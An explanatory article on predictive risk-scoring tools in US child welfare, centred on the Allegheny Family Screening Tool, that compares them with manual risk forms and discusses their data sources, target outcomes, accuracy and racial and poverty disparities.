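# Risk-Scoring Tools in Child Welfare: Responsible Data Science, Accountability and Fairness

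## How child protection agencies handle a report

Risk-scoring tools in child welfare are statistical models that estimate how likely a child is to come to harm or enter foster care. Researchers call them *predictive risk models*. They use records the government already holds, such as earlier reports about the family, court and jail records, and birth records. Each case gets a *risk score*, a number used to rank cases by the estimated chance of some later recorded event. Agencies use the scores to help staff decide which families to investigate and which open cases to review again.

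The best documented example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), a predictive risk model. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used it at its child protection hotline since August 2016. The tool estimates the chance that a court will remove a child from home within two years, and for most reports it gives the hotline worker a score from 1 to 20.

A risk score matters only through the decisions it informs, so the tools are hard to understand without knowing the procedure around them. In the United States, states set child protection policy and county agencies usually do the daily work. Federal law defines abuse and neglect, at a minimum, as an act or failure to act by a parent or caretaker that results in death, serious physical or emotional harm, or sexual abuse or exploitation, or that creates an imminent risk of serious harm. Each state adds its own definitions,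 which vary considerably.

### From the call to the court

*Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) lists four points at which a risk score can be used in a case: when the agency screens an incoming report, during an investigation, when a child may go into foster care, and when a child in foster care may return home.

A case begins with a *referral*, in which someone tells a child protection agency about suspected abuse or neglect. According to the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025), the federal government's annual statistical report, professionals who report as part of their job made 70.9 percent of the referrals that agencies acted on in fiscal 2023. Police and legal staff made 21.4 percent of these referrals, school staff 21.1 percent and medical staff 11.2 percent. State laws require most of these professionals to report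 what they suspect.

Hotline or intake staff then *screen* the referral. They *screen it in* if the agency should respond, usually with an investigation, and otherwise *screen it out*. They typically screen out a referral because it does not concern abuse or neglect, contains too little information to act on, or is another agency's responsibility.

Screening is the first stage at which an agency can use a risk score, and it is where the AFST is used. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the Allegheny procedure in detail. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also lead a research programme on risk modelling in human services. State staff first sort each call by its allegation. If the caller alleges abuse as Pennsylvania law defines it, the county must investigate. If the concern is neglect, a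 county screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor reviews the recommendation and makes the final decision. The screener has the caller's account and can also look up everyone named in the referral in a county data warehouse, which holds past foster care placements, adult arrest records and contact with other county services.

Before the AFST, the county gave screeners little guidance on how to weigh those records and could not check whether anyone had looked at them. Screeners also did not learn what later happened to the families, so they had little chance to improve with experience. The score is meant to condense information that a screener could see but might not have time to read. The software scores both neglect and abuse referrals, but the score is used only for neglect, because the law already determines whether abuse referrals are investigated.

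Other counties screen in groups. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) studies one where three or four teams, each of about five social workers, meet every weekday morning to go through the referrals received since the last meeting. One member looks up a data source while another types notes into a shared document. They have only minutes for each family, and they screen in about 30 percent. A screened-out family may get an offer of voluntary help or a visit from the police. Otherwise, the agency does not contact the family, and the parents often never find out that anyone reported them.

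After the agency screens in a report, an investigator visits the home, talks to the child, the parents and others such as teachers and relatives, and may collect medical information. States often require first contact within 24 hours for urgent cases and allow several days for others. Across the 44 states with data for fiscal 2023, the median of the states' average response times was 69 hours, according to the Children's Bureau. In the 43 states with usable staffing figures, the workers who handle responses completed an average of 66 each that year. Pennsylvania gives investigators 60 days from the referral to finish.

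The investigation ends in a finding. If the evidence meets the state's standard, the investigator *substantiates* the allegation and the child counts as a victim in federal statistics. Some states instead assign families at low or moderate risk to *alternative response*, in which a worker assesses the family's needs without making a finding about maltreatment. Many agencies also require investigators to fill in risk and safety forms, which predate predictive models.

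Agencies can also use a score during an investigation. The most widely used tool for this, Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, estimates the chance of a further maltreatment finding within 12 months. In Eiermann's account, it flags every child for whom that chance exceeds 50 percent. After a flag, the caseworker commonly rechecks the information from home visits, and a supervisor reviews the file independently. In Allegheny, investigators do not see the hotline score and work in regional offices away from the screeners, so the score can influence their work only by affecting which families they investigate.

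The investigator and a supervisor next decide whether to open a case for services. An open case can mean voluntary help, mandatory services or continued monitoring. *Removal*, taking a child from home and into foster care, can happen at any time during or after the investigation. In Pennsylvania, removal requires a court order, and the court looks for imminent and unresolved concerns about the child's safety. Some children are removed without a confirmed finding of maltreatment. For fiscal 2023, the Children's Bureau reported 105,153 instances of foster care for children with a confirmed finding and 40,076 for children without one, including some on the alternative response track.

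The last two points at which a score can be used are a child's placement in foster care and *reunification*, the child's return to the parents. Reunification is the most common way for children to leave care, accounting for 48 percent of exits according to Child Trends (2026).

### How many families this reaches

The newest national figures cover fiscal year 2024, which ended on September 30, 2024. The figures below come from *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), Child Welfare Monitor's critical commentary on the latest federal report, and *The Nation's Children* (2026), a fact sheet by the Child Welfare League of America (CWLA).

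| Fiscal 2024 | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals received (estimate) | 4,365,000 | Child Welfare Monitor |
| Referrals screened in that got a response | 2,058,720 | Child Welfare Monitor |
| Children with a confirmed finding | 532,228 | Child Welfare Monitor |
| Children with a confirmed finding who received services | 296,738 | CWLA |
| Other children who received services | 583,698 | CWLA |
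| Children who entered foster care | 170,955 | CWLA |
| Children in foster care at year's end | 328,963 | CWLA |

Agencies screened in 47.1 percent of referrals, down from 57.6 percent in 2017. Child Welfare Monitor attributes the decline to changes in policy and practice, including centralised hotlines and more structured screening. The number of referrals hardly changed between 2023 and 2024. Of the children who received an investigation or alternative response, 15.8 percent had a confirmed finding and 56.2 percent had an unsubstantiated one. Neglect is the most common type of confirmed maltreatment, at 65.4 percent in CWLA's breakdown, compared with 15.7 percent for physical abuse.

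These numbers depend on what agencies do at least as much as on what happens to children. New Jersey confirms maltreatment for 1.2 children in every 1,000 and Maine for 15.4, a much larger gap than any plausible difference in how much danger children face. Pennsylvania received 176,496 referrals in its neglect category in calendar year 2024 and 41,070 in its abuse category, but it leaves the neglect category out of what it sends to the federal data system. The national statistics therefore omit the referrals that the AFST helps to screen.

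Annual counts also don't show how many families ever come into contact with the system. To estimate this, demographers take the rates of first contact at each age and apply them to a hypothetical group of children from birth to 18. *Lifetime Prevalence of Investigating Child Maltreatment Among US Children* (Kim et al., 2017) used data from 2003 to 2014 to estimate that 37.4 percent of all children, and 53.0 percent of Black children, would be the subject of an investigation before 18. *Cumulative Risks of Child Welfare System Involvement in the United States, 2016-2023* (2026) lowers the estimate for all children to 32.2 percent. It also estimates that 9.0 percent will have a confirmed finding, 3.6 percent will enter foster care, and 0.9 percent will have their parents' legal rights ended by a court. The 53 percent figure is still widely used but probably overstates the current risk for Black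 children, given the general decline. Black children and American Indian and Alaska Native children still faced the highest risks of any group in 2023.

### Two ways to be wrong

When an agency screens out a report about a child in danger, the child may continue to be victimised, and Grimon and Mills note that deaths occur regularly. Using California investigations from 2014 to 2019, they calculate that most children with a first confirmed finding had an earlier referral that the agency did not investigate. This is limited evidence of bad screening, because some of those children may have been safe at the time of the earlier referral. States reported 1,773 deaths from maltreatment in fiscal 2024, but Child Welfare Monitor considers this figure unreliable because several states changed or misapplied their counting rules.

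The opposite mistake is to investigate or separate a family without need. The Network for Public Health Law's *Equity Concerns and Recommendations to Support Fair Practices*, a 2025 policy brief, collects evidence of the damage. Parents told Human Rights Watch that investigations were invasive and humiliating. Removal can do lasting harm to a child's health even when the child goes home within days. Fear of a referral leads some parents to avoid doctors, schools and benefit offices, where they might have found help. The brief also cites a correlation between contact with child protection and later depression, anxiety and school suspension. This is hard to interpret because families under investigation differ from other families in many ways, including poverty, and a correlation cannot separate the effect of the investigation from that of the troubles that led to it.

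Other things equal, an agency that investigates more families will miss fewer children in danger but disturb more families unnecessarily. Only better information can reduce both errors at once, and risk scores are meant to provide it.

A *false positive* is a case that a predictive tool flags as high risk but in which the predicted event does not occur. A *false negative* is a case that the tool does not flag but in which the event does occur. Both depend on the event that the model predicts, so they do not necessarily mean that a family was investigated needlessly or a child was left in danger. The AFST predicts removal within two years. If a neglected child gets a high score, the county sends help, and the child stays safely at home, the case counts as a false positive. If a child gets a high score and a court removes the child unnecessarily, the case counts as a correct prediction.

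### Disparity and accountability

A *racial disparity* is a difference in how often racial groups experience a decision or an outcome. Racial disparities in child protection are large. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite estimates that Black children are 88 percent more likely than White children to be the subject of an investigation, and more than twice as likely to enter foster care by 18. In Allegheny County, 13.5 percent of the population is Black, but more than half of all referrals involve a Black child.

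A racial disparity can have several causes. Black families are more often poor, and poverty raises the risk of maltreatment. Callers, screeners and investigators may also treat families in similar circumstances differently. Researchers therefore try to isolate the *unwarranted disparity*, the difference in treatment between groups of children who have the same potential for future maltreatment. In a Michigan study by Baron and colleagues, which Rittenhouse and colleagues discuss, calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than calls about White children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Screeners accounted for at most 19 percent of that gap, and investigators accounted for the rest. If other places resemble Michigan, a hotline tool acts on the smaller source of the unwarranted disparity.

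*Accountability* is the duty of an identifiable body to explain a decision, let others examine it, and correct or answer for it. This is hard even without a model, because state call-takers, a screener, a supervisor, an investigator and a judge share responsibility for a single removal in Pittsburgh. A score adds to the difficulty because the investigator does not know the score that may have contributed to the decision to investigate.

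*Responsible data science* refers to practices for choosing, building, testing, disclosing and monitoring data-driven tools so that they are valid, fair and accountable. People disagree sharply about whether these practices can justify scoring families. But the Network for Public Health Law finds that supporters and opponents agree that agencies must be open about how they develop a model and how it works.

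### How widely agencies use predictive models

Eiermann counts 20 US states in which child protection agencies have used predictive risk models since 2013, but StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, a news report from late 2025, describes use by "only a handful" of state and local agencies, including Los Angeles County and New York City. Twenty-one state and local agencies took part in a roundtable held by the federal Administration for Children and Families, which wants more states to adopt the models. Only four of the states represented (California, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania) had counties that used one.

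The two accounts measure different things. Eiermann's total counts any use since 2013, including single-county pilots and tools for open investigations, and some of the contracts for these have since ended. The total is therefore a fair measure of how many states have tried the technology, but it doesn't show well how many rely on it now. Erin Dalton, who directs Allegheny County's human services department, says agencies that hold off on adopting the tools often cite the quality of their own data. When StateScoop reported, Idaho was planning to pilot a system in January 2026 and launch it statewide in March. The system was to give workers risk scores at intake and during the supervision of open cases.

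## Risk assessment by judgement, checklist and point score

Child protection agencies estimated risk for decades before they had statistical models. A *risk assessment* is an estimate of how likely a family is to abuse or neglect a child in the future. Agencies cannot keep every case open or give every family intensive help, so they use risk assessments mainly to identify the families where maltreatment is most likely to happen again. Predictive risk models serve the same purpose using different information, and whether they are an improvement depends on how well the older methods work.

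### Risk, safety and the legal test

*Safety* concerns immediate danger, which an investigator assesses on first meeting the family, often with a short checklist. OJJDP's *Preventing Delinquency Through Improved Child Protection Services* (2001), a bulletin from the US Justice Department's juvenile justice office, reprints one with 12 yes-or-no items, such as whether a caregiver is violent or out of control. The items carry no points, and if any answer is "yes", the worker must make a safety plan. The worker starts with the least restrictive measure, such as asking a relative to keep watch, and turns to removing the child only if no arrangement at home would protect them.

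*Risk* concerns the months and years ahead. A child in a family with a long record of neglect may be safe on the day of the caseworker's visit. Another child may be in serious danger that day from a violent visitor who will never come back.

The legal test for investigating is whether the conduct the caller describes fits the state's definition of maltreatment. Kentucky's criteria for accepting a report cover the child's age, whether the agency can locate the child, the role of a caretaker and the type of maltreatment, according to the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, adopted in October 2026. A family's history may therefore suggest high risk even when the new call describes nothing that the law covers. Prediction is still needed. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) point out in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative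 State* that an agency that has established what happened must also consider whether it will happen again and whether stepping in would help.

### Unaided judgement

In the oldest method, a worker reads the file, talks to the family and decides. The worker can consider anything, including circumstances that no form lists, but different workers decide differently. OJJDP cites 1996 research that found decisions about children's safety varied significantly even among reputed experts. Baird, Wagner and colleagues (2001), in *Risk Assessment in Child Protective Services*, called some of the resulting actions "completely indefensible". They put much of the blame on working conditions, saying that agencies gave workers little guidance or training and rarely monitored their work.

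One remedy is to decide in groups. Haim and Vaithianathan report that agencies moved towards team procedures after observing that teams tend to predict risk better than individuals. This helps explain the morning screening meetings described above.

The other remedy is to fix in advance what workers must consider, or also how much each fact counts. Many people in child welfare thought maltreatment too complex for a short list of factors, but supporters of point scores see that complexity as a reason to use a formula. They argue that a person who faces dozens of facts weighs them differently from one day to the next, while a formula uses fewer facts but always weighs them in the same way. Psychologists have compared the two approaches in many fields. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health* (2025), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies),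 cites a review of 136 such comparisons, most of which favoured the formula, though some favoured human judgement.

### Consensus checklists

A *consensus* instrument is a list of risk factors that experts have agreed on. The worker rates the family on each factor and then judges the overall level of risk. *The Reliability and Predictive Validity of a Consensus-Based, Child Welfare Risk Assessment* (Shlonsky, Black and Barber, 2007) describes two of the better-known American versions, developed by Washington State and California, and a 23-item version that Ontario made compulsory across the province.

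A checklist of this kind makes it harder to overlook a factor. It does not specify how much weight each factor should get, so two workers who give identical ratings can still disagree about the family's level of risk.

### Actuarial forms and Structured Decision Making

An *actuarial* form replaces that last step with arithmetic. To build one, researchers take a large sample of old cases, perhaps 1,000, and record which possible risk factors each family showed at the time of the investigation. They then check which families came back to the agency through a new referral, a confirmed finding, an injury to a child or a placement in care. They put the factors most closely associated with coming back on the form, and each family's total score places it in one of three or four risk groups.

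The best-known actuarial form is part of *Structured Decision Making* (SDM), a set of tools from the Children's Research Center, a division of the National Council on Crime and Delinquency. The center's technique came from juvenile justice, where it was used to sort young offenders by their chance of reoffending. In Alaska and Michigan, the agency that ran juvenile justice also ran child protection, and its administrators asked for a similar tool for families. SDM now has tools for most decisions in a case, from how fast to respond to whether a child can go home. Only the risk form uses the outcomes of past cases, while the other tools are based largely on expert consensus. Haim and Vaithianathan call SDM the most common system in use today.

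The California Family Risk Assessment, as OJJDP reprints it, shows how the points work. Suppose someone reports a 24-year-old mother for neglect. She is the only adult in a home with two children and has severe money problems. The agency has received one earlier referral about her, also for neglect. The worker finds no drug use and no other difficulty on the list.

| Item on the neglect scale | Answer | Points |
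|---|---|---|
| Current referral is for neglect | Yes | 1 |
| Earlier referrals | One | 1 |
| Children in the home | Two | 0 |
| Adults in the home | One | 1 |
| Age of main caregiver | Under 30 | 1 |
| Severe financial difficulty | Yes | 1 |
| All other items | Nothing to count | 0 |
| **Total** | | **5** |

A total of 0 to 4 means low risk, 5 to 7 moderate, 8 to 12 high and 13 to 20 "intensive". On a separate scale for abuse, this mother scores one point for having more than one child, which puts her at low risk. The higher of the two levels counts, so her overall risk is moderate. If the worker also thought that she played down the complaint and had not complied satisfactorily with the investigation, she would score three more points on the neglect scale and move from moderate to high risk.

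Her first five points come from two allegations, her age, her income and her being a lone parent, none of which is a record of harm to a child. The last three depend on how one worker judges her attitude, so the result still involves a good deal of judgement even though the points are fixed. Some facts, such as a non-accidental injury to a child under two, put a family in the top group whatever its points. A worker may also change the level for other reasons with a supervisor's approval.

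The points may also predict risk better in one place than in another. OJJDP describes an early SDM that its developers adapted to each agency, with 11 local risk studies from Rhode Island to South Australia. Haim and Vaithianathan, writing 25 years later, report that agencies typically use the same weights across many states and counties without validating them locally. Vaithianathan builds competing models, but the criticism is fair, and the consequences may differ by race. *An evaluation of the racial equity of the actuarial Family risk assessment* found racial bias in the SDM form used in Queensland, Australia, and found that practitioners' discretion did not reduce it.

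### How well the forms predict

Researchers test a form for *reliability*, meaning whether different workers give the same case the same rating, and for *predictive validity*, meaning whether the ratings match what happens later. Baird (1997), in *Child Abuse and Neglect*, compared the reliability of Michigan's actuarial form with that of the Washington and California consensus forms. None came close to full agreement between raters, but Michigan's did much better than the other two, which fell "well below what could be considered adequate". Baird and Wagner (2000), in *Relative Validity of Actuarial--and Consensus-Based Risk Assessment Systems*, tested whether each system sorted cases into groups with different rates of later maltreatment, and concluded that the actuarial approach was more accurate.

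Baird and Wagner had a stake in the answer because they had also done research behind the Children's Research Center's first forms. Reviewers without that connection have mostly agreed with them. *Risk and safety assessment in child welfare* (D'Andrade, Austin and Benton, 2008) found stronger predictive validity for actuarial forms, though from a small number of studies with differing definitions.

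The usual measure of predictive validity is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a tool gives a randomly chosen child who later came to harm a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen child who did not. Tossing a coin would achieve 0.5, and a perfect tool 1.0. *Predicting child maltreatment* (Van der Put, Assink and Boekhout van Solinge, 2017) pooled 30 studies and found an AUC of 0.681. The 2025 meta-analysis pooled 28 studies, covering 136,700 participants, and found 0.686. A typical tool therefore ranks about 68 or 69 of every 100 such pairs correctly, which is a medium-sized effect by the convention used in the 2025 meta-analysis.

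The two analyses disagree about which kind of tool is best. Van der Put and colleagues found that actuarial instruments outperformed clinical ones. In the 2025 analysis, actuarial tools averaged 0.662 and consensus tools 0.580, but the difference was not statistically significant, perhaps because only four of the 27 tools were consensus-based. The highest average, 0.751, went to *structured clinical judgement*, in which practitioners use a research-based guide to what they should examine but reach their own conclusions. These averages cannot show which method would do best on the same cases, because they come from different tools tested on different families in different countries.

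Results from everyday use are more modest. *The validity and utility of the California Family Risk Assessment* (Johnson, 2011) studied the California form prospectively, under field conditions. The form's AUC in California was 0.63, a small effect. Among 491 Dutch families referred to intensive support services, it was 0.69. The Dutch researchers raised this to 0.80 by keeping only the items that predicted well and adding new ones, but items usually predict better for the families used to select them than for other families.

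All these figures have the same weakness as the AFST's false positives. An agency that acts on a high rating may prevent the harm and so make the rating look wrong. OJJDP raises this problem for safety checklists, because researchers cannot see whether the danger was real once a child has been removed.

### Comparing forms with caseworkers' notes

Investigators usually leave two accounts of a case, a completed form and a set of narrative *casenotes*. Saxena and colleagues compared the two for about 2,000 cases from Washington State in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*. The workers had used the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a version of the state's consensus form that more than 30 states have adopted. An earlier project had converted the notes into numerical codes, and 11 risk factors appeared in both records.

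The form showed no risk in 31.5 percent of cases where the notes described an unsafe home, 27.2 percent where they described economic hardship, and 22.6 percent where they described a lack of basic resources. Conversely, the form showed moderate or higher risk in 45.4 percent of cases where the notes indicated no risk from a child's inability to protect themselves.

Saxena and colleagues warn that these are not error rates. The same worker produced both records, and neither measures the truth. A worker might mark sexual abuse as high risk on the form because it occurred, but write in the notes that no risk remains because the mother has acted to protect the child. The comparison does show that a model trained only on the forms would miss much of what the workers knew.

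The study also modelled which items were associated with a high overall risk rating. Poor cooperation with the agency had the largest odds ratio, with each step up that scale multiplying the odds of a high rating by about 1.5. Because workers score the items and also give the overall rating, this result is evidence of how workers judge families and reveals very little about what endangers children. A parent who distrusts the agency may be rated high risk for that reason alone.

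In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) tested whether two forms or caseworkers' notes could predict if a child would return to their parents. They studied 277 families served by a Midwestern agency that works to reunite parents and children. One form asks parents about their attitudes to parenting, and caseworkers use the other to rate how the family is functioning. The researchers used software to sort the casenotes into 19 topics. They then trained 14 classifiers, using two types of algorithm on each of seven combinations of the form and casenote data.

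The best classifier that used only the forms was right 86.4 percent of the time. Another classifier matched that accuracy by predicting reunification for everyone, since more than 80 percent of the families were reunited. The best forms-only classifier identified only 16.7 percent of the cases in which the child did not go home. A classifier based on the casenotes identified 35.7 percent of them, but its overall accuracy was lower, at 70.2 percent.

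Moon and colleagues conclude that researchers should move away from predictive algorithms in child welfare and use casenotes to understand how the system works. Their samples are too small to support that conclusion. The percentages imply that the classifier found one of the six children who did not go home in the forms-only test, and five of the 14 in the casenotes test. Reunification is also a decision by caseworkers and courts, and is different from maltreatment. Neither form is an actuarial scale like California's, so the study provides little evidence about SDM. It better supports the narrower point that a classifier can have high overall accuracy and still miss most cases of the rarer outcome.

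Another objection to any single score is that it reflects risks and protections only on the day someone fills in the form. Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*, found that both shift throughout a case, sometimes because of what the agency does.

### Is the accuracy of manual tools "minimal"?

The federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF) is more critical of manual tools than most validation research. Its 2026 issue brief in favour of predictive models, *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, describes manual tools as slow to complete, open to human error and influence, and built on questions and weights with "minimal predictive accuracy".

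The complaint about human influence is well founded, as the cooperation items show. The claim about accuracy is too sweeping. It reasonably describes consensus checklists (0.580), and it may be true of an actuarial form in a county where nobody has checked the weights. But actuarial forms in general predict moderately well, though less well than their early supporters hoped.

An automated model therefore has to outperform a baseline that is already better than chance, and its developers' AUC figures alone cannot show that it does. If a model predicts removal and a form predicts repeated maltreatment, one may score higher because its outcome is easier to predict. A fair test would apply both to the same families and check their predictions against the same later events. It would also have to include the decisions workers make when using each tool.

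## What the models predict and from which records

A predictive risk model uses records that government offices made for other purposes, such as paying a benefit or booking someone into jail, whereas a manual form relies on a worker's answers. Early on, the model's developers choose which records to use as *predictors*, the inputs to the model, and which later event it will learn to predict, called the *target outcome*. Many disputes about these tools arise from one of these two choices.

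### Linked records in Allegheny County

By 2017 Allegheny County's data warehouse held more than 640 million records on about a million people, from 29 areas of human services, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017). Combining these records requires *data linkage*, working out which entries in separate databases belong to the same person. The county gives each person a client number and uses matching software to find duplicates. In *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019), a collection of reports on the AFST, officials concede that the software misses some duplicates. When that happens, a score leaves out any records filed under a person's second number.

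For the first version of the AFST, the developers used 76,964 records from 2010 to 2014, each representing one child on one referral. They looked up everyone named in the referral, including siblings, parents, the alleged perpetrator and other adults in the home. They counted events in the 90, 180, 365 and 548 days before the call, and turned each kind of history into several variables. A father's jail record, for instance, could become one variable for whether he had ever been in the county jail and another for how many days he had spent there. This produced more than 800 variables, and the developers kept 112 of them after statistical tests.

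*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) reports that Version 2, which the county introduced in December 2018, added birth records and the allegation in the current call, which the first version had ignored. The birth records include the mother's age, education and marital status, whether she smoked before pregnancy, and who paid for the delivery. The developers dropped benefit records and most of the behavioural health fields, which cover mental health and addiction treatment, because the source agencies had changed how they recorded this information and the live data no longer matched the data used to build the model.

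The AFST also counts earlier referrals that investigators did not substantiate, because these help predict later events. Pennsylvania requires the county to delete an unfounded report after a year and 120 days, and the model can use it until then. In April 2017 about 10 percent of referrals got no score because the warehouse held only basic facts about the family, such as age and address.

Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that some explained away disagreements with a score by saying that it relied too much on historical data and lacked context. This criticism applies because the models use past records. For example, a record that a mother entered treatment two years ago does not establish whether she is well today.

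### Models built on fewer records

Most agencies have no such warehouse. Douglas County, a wealthy suburb of Denver, has a screening model built from only two state systems, one for child protection and one for benefits. Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019), in *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*, list 460 predictors, excluding race. Of these, 155 describe the family's child welfare history and 218 its use of benefit programmes, including denials and sanctions.

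A research team in California built a prototype from child protection records alone. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarises the results in a 2024 review of research. The team compared the 7 percent of children whom the model rated riskiest with an equally large group whom the state's Structured Decision Making form rated riskiest. In the model's group, 74.9 percent later entered foster care and 33.0 percent later had a substantiated allegation of abuse. In the form's group, the figures were 50.3 and 12.8 percent.

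This comes closer to the fair test described above, though the agency records the outcomes and the review comes from a county with an interest in defending its own model. It suggests that an agency can improve on a manual form without linking jail or medical files. The AFST's developers did not expect adding birth, homelessness and school records to make the first version much more accurate. A county needs some other reason to search extra records if they add little accuracy.

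Models that use only health records do worse. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* describes a model built to identify abuse and neglect from the bills that doctors and hospitals send to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The model flagged 98.5 percent of the children with recorded maltreatment, but it also wrongly flagged about 90 percent of those without it (a specificity of 9.5 percent). Its AUC was 0.622, lower than that of a typical manual form.

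### Why poorer families leave more records

The AFST draws on records of *publicly funded* mental health and addiction treatment. Suppose two mothers receive the same treatment for depression, one at a clinic that the county pays for and the other through her employer's insurance. The warehouse holds the dates of the first mother's treatment and nothing about the second's. Version 2 includes a variable for having no behavioural health history, and the second mother gets the same value on it as a woman who has never been ill. (Whether a county may reuse treatment records in this way without asking the patient is a question of privacy law.)

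The model still contains indicators of poverty after the removal of benefit records. Version 2 has variables for whether Medicaid paid for the child's birth and whether the poverty rate in the family's ZIP code exceeds 30 percent. Callers also report conditions related to poverty. According to NCJA's news digest *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, the neglect cases that the AFST scores range from inadequate housing to poor hygiene. The model's allegation categories include "No/Inadequate Home."

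The county replies that using a public service does not automatically raise a score. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services found that, in the first version of the model, 45 percent of families who received benefits had lower scores than similar families who did not. The effect depended on who used the service, what kind it was, how recently they used it and for how long. This is a good answer to the claim that the model simply penalises people for being on benefits, but it does not address the missing records of people who pay for services privately. Because the model has detailed evidence about one group and little about the other, it can miss danger in a well-off family as well as exaggerate it in a poor one.

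Poverty also raises the actual risk of maltreatment, so a model that excluded every variable related to poverty would probably predict less well. But a variable that improves prediction can still place most of the scrutiny on people who had no choice about leaving a record.

Allegheny's designers took some account of this in Hello Baby, a separate programme that offers support to families with newborns. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County* (2020) describes the programme's data as "universal". The model uses records of births, child protection, homeless services and the justice system, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Hello Baby*. Birth records cover every family, but the other three sets include only people who have come into contact with those services, and poor people do so more often.

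### Choosing an event to predict

Developers predict a *proxy*, a recorded event that stands in for maltreatment, because no database records maltreatment itself. Much abuse goes unnoticed, and a confirmed finding is an investigator's conclusion.

The AFST's developers considered several outcomes to predict. Deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment are the least ambiguous, but they are too rare to train a model on. In about five years of referrals, the developers found only 21 children who had suffered such an event more than 50 days after a call about them. Confirmed findings of maltreatment were also unsuitable, because Pennsylvania has no very meaningful definition of one for neglect referrals, which make up most of the total. The remaining options were new referrals and removals from home.

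The developers built the first version around two models, each based on what should follow a good screening decision. One estimated the chance of a new referral within two years if the agency screened the child out, because nobody should need to call again about a child whose report was rightly dismissed. The other estimated the chance of removal within two years if the agency screened the child in, because a family that was rightly investigated should turn out to have serious problems, and removal is the clearest recorded sign of these. The screener saw one number, the highest score that either model gave to any child on the referral.

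Re-referral was a poor proxy. A high score could mean that separated parents were fighting over custody and kept reporting each other. Black children are also most overrepresented at the referral stage, so a model that predicts referral carries that imbalance into its scores. Screeners told the developers that the calls with high re-referral scores did not seem to be the ones that needed investigation, and a comparison with hospital injuries showed that the re-referral model added nothing to the removal model. Re-referral also depends on who has to report. Pennsylvania widened that group in late 2014, and the re-referral model did worse on that year's calls, while the removal model did not show a similar decline. Version 2 dropped re-referral and predicted only removal.

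Other developers have made different choices.

| Model | Main records | Target outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AFST, version 1 | Child protection, jail, juvenile probation, benefits, behavioural health | New referral within two years if screened out; removal within two years if screened in |
| AFST, version 2 | As above, without benefits and with births | Removal within two years |
| Douglas County | Child protection, benefits | Removal within two years |
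| Hello Baby | Births, child protection, homeless services, justice | Removal before age three |

Rapid Safety Feedback predicts a further maltreatment finding. *Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms Identifying Children at Increased Risk*, an Ohio study, had no child protection data and inferred removals from changes in children's Medicaid codes. One of those codes covers adoption as well as foster care, so an inferred removal may actually be an adoption.

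The county's public descriptions of the AFST are less precise than its technical reports. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the score on its current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years. On another page with the same title, it describes the score as the likelihood of "future involvement in child welfare". The model was trained to predict removal from home, which differs from both because a child can suffer harm and stay at home, and most involvement with child welfare never leads to removal.

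### Does the model predict harm, or the agency?

A model trained on removals predicts the agency's own actions. If staff have been too quick to take children from certain kinds of family, the model will rate those families as high risk and appear accurate when the agency again removes their children too quickly. Vaithianathan and colleagues call this a valid concern about their own tool.

The county first replies that a judge orders each removal after hearing lawyers for the parents, the child and the county, so the outcome is "reasonably independent" of the agency. This is only partly convincing, because the judge rules on cases the agency chooses to bring, using evidence the agency has largely gathered. The county's argument would be stronger for re-referrals, which come from the community, but it dropped that outcome.

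The stronger reply uses hospital records, which the agency does not create. *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, *JAMA Pediatrics*, 2020) linked Allegheny referrals from April 2010 to May 2016 with visits and admissions at Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. It covered 47,305 children and compared the 5 percent with the highest removal scores to the 50 percent with the lowest.

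| Hospital encounter | Highest 5% of scores | Lowest 50% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 per 100 children | 4.9 per 100 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 per 100 | 0.2 per 100 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 per 100 | 0.1 per 100 |

To check whether high-scoring children simply go to hospital more often, the researchers also looked at cancer, which maltreatment does not cause, and found no association with the score. In the county's earlier analysis, children with the top score were 17 times as likely as those with the bottom score to have a hospital visit for a physical assault, but only 1.4 times as likely to have one for an accidental fall. If the score only reflected how often families use hospitals, the two ratios should be more alike.

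These results make it hard to argue that the AFST predicts only official behaviour, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Comparing the top 5% with the bottom half leaves out everyone in between, including most of the families screeners are unsure about. The earlier analysis also used each child's highest score from any referral, even one made after the injury, and an injury can itself prompt a referral.

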